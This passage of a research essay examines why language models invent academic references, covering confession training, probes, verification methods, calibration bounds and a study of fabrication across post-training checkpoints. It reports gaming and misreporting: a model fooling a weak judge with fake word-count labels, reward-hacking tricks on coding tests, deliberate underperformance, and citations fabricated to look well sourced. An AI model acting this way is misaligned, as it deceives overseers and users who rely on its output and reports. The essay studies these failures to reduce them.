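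OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5's reasoning model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination. On average, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it broke them in half of all cases, it failed to confess about 9% of the time when it did so, but if it broke them in a tenth of cases, that figure would be 44%.

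A model can give a dishonest answer and then confess honestly. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which helped it fool a weak judge. In its confession, it admitted missing the required counts. When researchers trained both outputs against that judge, the model learned to trick the judge in its answers, while its confessions became more accurate.

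Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in terms of expected reward in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. If an honest solution to a coding task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, the trick has the higher expected reward. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but a model that has cheated can point to the line of code where it cheated. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing honestly has the higher expected reward.

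This argument is much weaker for references. A model that has invented a paper has no line of code to point to, and a judge without a search tool cannot confirm that the paper doesn't exist. The safest confession might be a general warning that none of the references have been verified, which wouldn't help distinguish real references from invented ones.

OpenAI also found that when confessions failed, the model had usually been confused by ambiguous instructions or had not detected its mistake. For fabricated references, the main uncertainty is whether the model can detect the mistake. If it has no information that a title is invented, training it to be honest won't help it report the fabrication.

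In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that it had broken a specific instruction, where before it had often said it was unsure. An exception was a test for deliberate underperformance, on which the trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say why. They also warn that a confession may reveal only the faults that someone thought to ask about. For a confession to reveal an invented reference, the model would have to list an instruction to cite only real works among its objectives.

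Confessions worked even when the model had answered without a chain of thought, so they do not depend on readable reasoning. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model, unlike an outside monitor, has access to its internal states from when it wrote the answer. They have not yet tested whether this helps, for instance by comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's. The advantage may be small for references, because the probes Obeso and colleagues trained worked almost as well on other models' text.

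## The argument that fabrication is a failure to report

Training a model to confess to an invented reference can work only if the model has the information that it invented it. If models usually do have this information, fabrication is a report failure. That argument has five premises:

1. Some signal in the model or its answers separates real references from invented ones.
2. The signal is present while the model writes the reference.
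3. The signal concerns whether this particular work exists.
4. The model could act on the signal, for instance by leaving the reference out.
5. The model does not act on it, for some reason other than missing information.

The conclusion depends on all five, and it could hold for some references but not others. A clumsy blend of two titles may leave a clear signal. GPT-4 gave the same real authors every time for the invented operations research textbook, so that reference may leave almost no signal.

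### Whether a signal exists while the model writes

For strong models, there is good evidence that a signal separates real references from fabricated ones. GPT-4's combined checks had an AUC of 0.927, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 94% of real references and 4% of invented ones. The main objection is that Naser's classifier scored 0.876 from the wording alone. If anyone can detect the signal by reading the finished reference, it gives no reason to think that the model had something to report. The studies of reference probes did not include such a classifier, so their results don't answer this objection.

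There is much less evidence that the signal is present while the model is writing the reference. The reference probes are applied to words the model has already chosen. The best evidence of an earlier signal is Kazei's result on Llama 3.2 3B, but it comes from short factual questions and did not hold for Qwen3-1.7B.

A further problem is that a title can become false partway through. GPT-4's operations research textbook, for instance, became an invention only when the model added "and Decision Making" to the real title. Before those words, the hidden state could contain at most a forecast, such as a sign that the model recalls few books on the topic. That might be enough for the model to shorten the list, but it could not show which entry would be false.

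This objection is weaker for reasoning models. They can draft a list out of the user's sight, check each title and drop some, so the signal only has to be available before the final answer.

### Whether unfamiliarity is enough

If the signal indicates only that a title is unfamiliar, calling the fabrication a failure to report seems to overstate what the model could have reported.

However, unfamiliarity is much stronger evidence of invention when a model checks its own references than when it checks someone else's list. Suppose a model writes 50 real titles, of which it recognises 45, and 50 invented ones, of which it recognises 5. Of the 50 titles it does not recognise, 45 are invented. Suppose the same model then checks someone else's list of 95 real papers and 5 invented ones, and recognises 57 of the real papers and none of the invented ones. Of the 43 titles it does not recognise, 5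 are invented.

A weaker version of the argument therefore remains plausible. A model may present a title as established without mentioning that it has no trace of that title, which would be a failure to state uncertainty. There is little support for the stronger version, in which the model represents the work as non-existent and presents it as real anyway. Neither version covers invented titles that the model treats as familiar.

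### From recognising inventions to the cause of them

Agrawal and colleagues argue from their results that if a model can identify its own hallucinated references, it already has enough information to hallucinate less, so the root of the problem may lie in how it generates text and not in its training or internal representations. They conclude more cautiously that hallucination "is not entirely a problem of training".

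The strength of this inference depends on what counts as generation. In a narrow sense, generation is the random choice among likely next words. Fabrication can happen without that randomness. Naboulsi collected 43,200 answers at temperature 0, which removes it, and many still contained invented citations.

In a wider sense, generation includes any procedure that runs the same weights, such as one that writes titles, checks them and discards the doubtful ones. In that sense the inference is correct for GPT-4, because the checks remove more fabricated titles than real ones. But the combined check needed 36 further answers for each title, and the disagreement between author lists appears only in those answers, after the model has written the title.

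The contrast between training and generation is also less sharp than it looks, because a model's tendency to supply five references when asked for five, rather than stop at three, comes from its training. A model could have all the information it needs to decline and still have learned not to decline. Agrawal and colleagues did not change how any model was trained, so their experiment could not separate these causes.

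Recognising a fabricated reference does not supply a real one either. With a perfect check, GPT-4's lists of five titles would shrink to 2.7 on average, and Llama 2 13B's to 1.2. The report-failure argument still holds, because it requires only that the model could have left out the fabricated titles. But a user who needs more papers would have to turn to a search engine or a model that has learned more of the literature.

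### Why good discrimination does not guarantee few fabrications

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a result implying that a model that rarely writes invented titles can also tell them from real ones. The converse, that a model able to tell them apart would rarely write invented ones, seems natural, but their proof doesn't establish it.

Their result covers any kind of text, and titles make a simple example. Let V be the set of real titles and E the much larger set of plausible titles that belong to no work. Assume that the training text contains only real titles. Now build a test set in which half the items are real titles, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half are invented titles, drawn evenly from E. To sort the test set, call a title valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E|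 is the number of invented titles, and invalid otherwise. The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an invented title, and err_iiv is the share of the test set that the sorting rule gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

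Each sorting mistake means that the model gives some probability to invented titles. If the rule accepts 10% of invented titles, the model writes each of those with a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes invented titles at least 10% of the time. If the rule rejects real titles that make up 10% of the training text, a calibrated model must put about 10% of its output below the threshold. Nearly all of that output is invented titles, because there are few real titles below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the test set contributes only half of err_iiv.

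For example, if there are 1,000 real titles and a million invented ones, if the rule gets 10% of the test set wrong, and if δ is 0.01, then err is at least 0.2 − 0.001 − 0.01, or about 19%.

The inequality sets a minimum for fabrication but no maximum. Suppose a model puts 60% of its output on the 1,000 real titles, spread evenly, and 40% on just 100 of the million invented ones. The rule accepts every real title and only those 100 invented ones, so it gets 0.005% of the test set wrong, and δ is 0. The model is almost perfect at telling valid titles from invalid ones, yet 40% of the titles it writes are invented. The error rate on the test set is low because the test set counts all million invented titles equally, and the model writes only 100 of them.

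A miscalibrated model can also fabricate references even if it sorts real titles from invented ones perfectly. If the 40% were spread evenly over the million invented titles, each would fall below the threshold and the rule would make no mistakes, but δ would be 0.4. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to remove such a gap, because scaling up the probabilities above the threshold would improve the model's predictions. Later training can bring the gap back.

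The AUCs from self-checks cannot replace err_iiv in this inequality. Those experiments test a model on references it invented, the 100 favourites in the example, which are probably the hardest to recognise. They also use a separate question or a probe, whereas the sorting rule uses the model's probability of writing the title. A model could answer every existence question correctly and still fabricate often, because ordinary generation does not require it to check whether a reference exists.

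### Facts that appear only once

The inequality does explain errors when a model cannot tell valid outputs from invalid ones. The clearest case is an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that a model cannot infer from patterns in other facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier bound for such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much of the whole the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about 20% of the birthdays in new text will be new to the model. A calibrated model must reserve about that much probability for unseen birthdays. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to false ones.

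Titles are arbitrary in the same sense, but Kalai and Vempala expect most of them to appear more than once in the training text. Authors and publishers want publications to be found, and even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. Few titles should be missing from the training text, apart from those of very recent papers, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent references. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to their work, restates the underlying condition that hallucination is unavoidable for a calibrated model when the share of unseen facts exceeds a small error term.

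Kalai and Vempala did not count how often titles appear, so this remains an informed guess. It is consistent with the many real references that models can write, but it does not explain the invented ones. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another cause, since a model's weights have to encode much besides titles. This explanation fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1's records became nearly verbatim only above roughly 1,200 citations, because a title in that many reference lists has appeared far more than once.

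If limited capacity causes fabrication, the model may have retained no papers on a topic and so lack the information it needs to answer the request. But it may still detect that it can recall none, which is all it needs to decline. The argument's last premise is about this second kind of information, so the report-failure argument fails only if that is missing too.

### Methods that act on a check

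Several methods make a model or its surrounding software withhold doubtful output. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them, and revises the draft. If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model asks where she was born. The answer, Chicago, is a reason to drop her from the list.

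The model was Llama 65B, a base model from Meta prompted with worked examples. On 56 questions about people with a given profession and birthplace, its draft lists averaged 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones. After verification, they averaged 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong. The share of correct names rose from 17% to 36%, so most remaining names were still wrong.

About 17% of the names in the draft lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. This gap may mean that the model had information it failed to use while writing the lists. It may also arise because a model can sometimes recall a fact in only one direction. Listing requires recall from a city to people, while verification requires recall from a person to a city.

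The method worked best when the model answered the questions without seeing its draft. When the draft was still in the prompt, the share of correct names rose only to 29%, because the model tended to repeat its own errors. Open questions also worked slightly better than yes-or-no questions on a harder set of lists, where 22% of the entries were correct compared with 19%. Both results support asking for a reference's authors in a new session.

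References are a harder case than politicians, however, because an invented title has no true author to compare with the draft. The check has to rely on disagreement, or on the model replying that it doesn't recognize the work.

Obeso and colleagues' software instead acts on an internal signal, stopping an answer when a probe fires, but they consider it impractical because it loses too many right answers. In a few examples, they also noticed that the model sometimes acknowledged uncertainty more when they trained the probe together with small changes to the model and did little to keep the model's behaviour fixed. They had trained those changes to detect hallucinations, not to make the model cautious, so this hints that a detection signal can influence what the model writes.

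The table compares the methods that have results on both right and wrong answers. The last column shows how much each method multiplied the odds that an answer it didn't withhold is right. Withholding answers at random would give 1.

| Method and test | Wrong answers removed | Right answers lost | Gain in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only titles with perfect author agreement (GPT-4) | 97% | 37% | 19 |
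| Separate verification questions, lists of people (Llama 65B) | 77% | 36% | 2.8 |
| Separate verification questions, Wikipedia categories (Llama 65B) | 62% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Stop when the probe fires, short questions (Llama 3.3 70B) | 83% | 55% | 2.6 |
| Refusal training, errors with weak links to the name (Llama 3 8B) | 82% | 30% | 3.9 |

The gain of 19 in the first row is very rough because it depends on a single fabricated title. The last row leaves out errors from strong associations, where the training did not help. The other gains are between 2.5 and 2.8. If a method with a gain of 2.7 worked equally well on GPT-4's titles from 2023, the fabricated share would fall from 47% to about 25%.

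Only the first row concerns references. For the other rows, the number of real references lost would depend on how well a model recognises the obscure works that a researcher is most likely to need help finding.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to revise its own claims, using prompts that call for long factual answers. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, the model receives a new prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retraction or correction, and that score forms part of the reward. These probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training cannot raise its score just by changing its own hidden states.

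The trained system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 points came from the model hallucinating less in its first draft, and 13 came from retractions and corrections that fixed a claim. The remaining 35 came from inserting the revisions into the answer as the model wrote it, which reduced hallucinations in the rest of the answer. For each revision, the researchers also sampled 32 candidates and kept the one the probes scored highest.

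This is the best evidence that a system can act on an internal signal, but most of the gain required the probes to keep running beside the model. The original model, without the training, achieved a reduction of about 31% when used with the probes and inserted revisions. The 10 points are the closest measure of what the model learned to do unaided. The result covers claims of every kind, so the reduction for references could be larger or smaller. A drop in hallucinations also does not by itself show how many true claims the system retracted.

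A model needs only the signal that a reference is false to retract it, but to correct it, the model also needs a true fact to replace the false one, which it may not have if it invented a paper on a narrow topic. Kalai and Vempala point out that writers of ordinary training text seldom stop mid-sentence to admit they have no idea, so a model that only predicts text will rarely retract. Models may therefore need training to use even a reliable signal.

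### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues propose that models fail to decline because of how they are tested, an explanation that does not depend on missing information. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while declining scores 0. Guessing is always at least as good, so developers who tune models to do well on these tests teach them to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

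*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining. At a target of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. If c is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is c − 9(1 − c), which is positive only when c is above 0.9. A model with a usable estimate of c then does best by declining whenever the estimate is below 0.9.

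A model may guess even when told to answer only if it knows. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none had the right title or year. The DeepSeek chatbot said the degree was from Harvard and Meta's Llama model said MIT, but he completed it at Carnegie Mellon.

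The grading argument plausibly explains failures to report, but the ten benchmarks mostly test reasoning, mathematics and programming, and none tests reading lists. Experiments are needed to determine whether such incentives produce fabricated references.

### Fabrication before and after post-training

Naboulsi's study set out to test whether fabricated citations are a form of reward hacking, in which training rewards a stand-in for the real goal and the model learns to satisfy the stand-in. An answer that cites sources looks well supported to a judge who does not check them.

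The 900 questions fell into three equal groups. One asked for well-known works, another for real works with 2 to 49 citations, and the last for works that do not exist, so any citation would be false. Each group covered law, medicine and academic research. Naboulsi tested these questions on twelve checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). The checkpoints came from three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion weights, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family had a base model and versions from three successive stages of post-training. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was invented, so an answer without citations counted as not fabricated.

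On questions about little-cited works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final ones. Most of the rise came in the first stage of post-training, when a model learns to imitate example answers, and the rates for the last two stages were indistinguishable. The base models' low rate reflects how rarely they gave a citation more than how accurate they were. Across all questions and prompts, OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in 5% of its answers and the final version in 76%.

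Naboulsi also varied the prompt while leaving the weights unchanged. One version added nothing to the question, and another asked for at least two academic citations. A later analysis added three more checkpoints, including a base model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B. These are the estimated shares of answers with an invented citation:

| Checkpoints | No extra instruction | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
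| Base models (of 12 checkpoints) | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models (of 12) | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| Base models (of 15) | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Post-trained models (of 15) | 35.2% | 74.9% |

With twelve checkpoints, asking for citations raised fabrication by 39.5 points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in base models, a difference of 47.8 points. With fifteen, the difference was 41.5 points. The rise among post-trained models was nearly the same in both analyses. The drop among base models is fragile, because the three original base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, whereas Qwen2.5-72B went from 47.8% to 71.7%.

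A request for citations might increase fabrication by producing longer answers, which have more room for invented citations. Naboulsi therefore included a prompt that asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. In post-trained models, the request for citations led to 28.4 points more fabrication than this prompt did. The gap was 12.6 points under the labelling procedure that Naboulsi had fixed in advance. That procedure accepted every citation labelled real in the database search, but only 12 of 20 such citations were real when checked by hand, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

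The number of citations is also a confound. The prompt asked for at least two, and one invented citation is enough to make an answer count as fabricated. If each citation had an independent 40% chance of being invented, 40% of answers with one citation would contain an invention, and 64% of answers with two. In the analysis of fifteen checkpoints, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio for the difference between base and post-trained models from 6.75 to 2.28. Much of the effect therefore comes from models citing more.

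Before collecting the data, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about little-cited real works. A model that fabricates only because it cannot recall the right work should treat these questions much like the ones with no right answer. Naboulsi reasoned that if training rewards answers that look well sourced, the two groups should differ, because an honest answer to each looks different. The prediction failed, as fabrication rose steeply in all three groups and the additional rise for little-cited works was not statistically significant. In a larger analysis with fifteen checkpoints, the estimated additional rise was slightly negative. That analysis had about an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size at the usual significance level.

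Naboulsi also tested whether a careless judge would favour the models that fabricate more. He trained a simple preference model on Tülu 3's answers, using only the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the author names and venues looked. On pairs of OLMo 2 answers, it preferred the post-trained model's answer 86% of the time. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, it did so 52% of the time, and nearly all of those pairs were tied. The preference model was therefore rewarding the number of citations, and there is no sign that convincing details influenced it. Because it was a stand-in built for the study, it shows what a careless reward could favour, not what developers actually rewarded.

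### Obedience as a rival explanation

Naboulsi concludes that fabricated citations may be reward hacking, but that the study does not prove this because plain instruction-following could produce the same results. Post-trained models comply with explicit requests more readily. If a model must supply two citations and recalls only one, it will invent the other, even if its training never rewarded invention. Neither the length control nor the preference model rules this out.

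Both explanations count against the idea that missing knowledge alone determines how often a model fabricates references. The model had the same weights, and so the same knowledge of the literature, under both prompts, but the share of answers with an invented citation more than doubled.

But that doesn't establish that the model is failing to report what it knows. A program that couldn't tell real titles from invented ones would show the same jump if it always gave two citations when asked for two. Naboulsi acknowledges that a model with no representation of this difference could also fabricate citations.

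The study's fourth prompt asked for citations but added that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation and that the model could say it was uncertain. Across the twelve checkpoints, 31.9% of answers to this prompt contained a citation, compared with 67.7% when the question had no extra instruction. Many of these models can evidently leave out citations when the prompt invites them to.

If the invitation mostly removed citations that the model would have invented and left the real ones in place, the model had usable information that it did not act on under the ordinary prompt. If it removed real and invented citations at the same rate, the model only cited less. Comparing each model's answers to the same question under the two prompts would distinguish these cases, provided that the comparison covers little-cited works as well as famous ones. With famous works alone, a model could pass by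 keeping the references that any model would recall.
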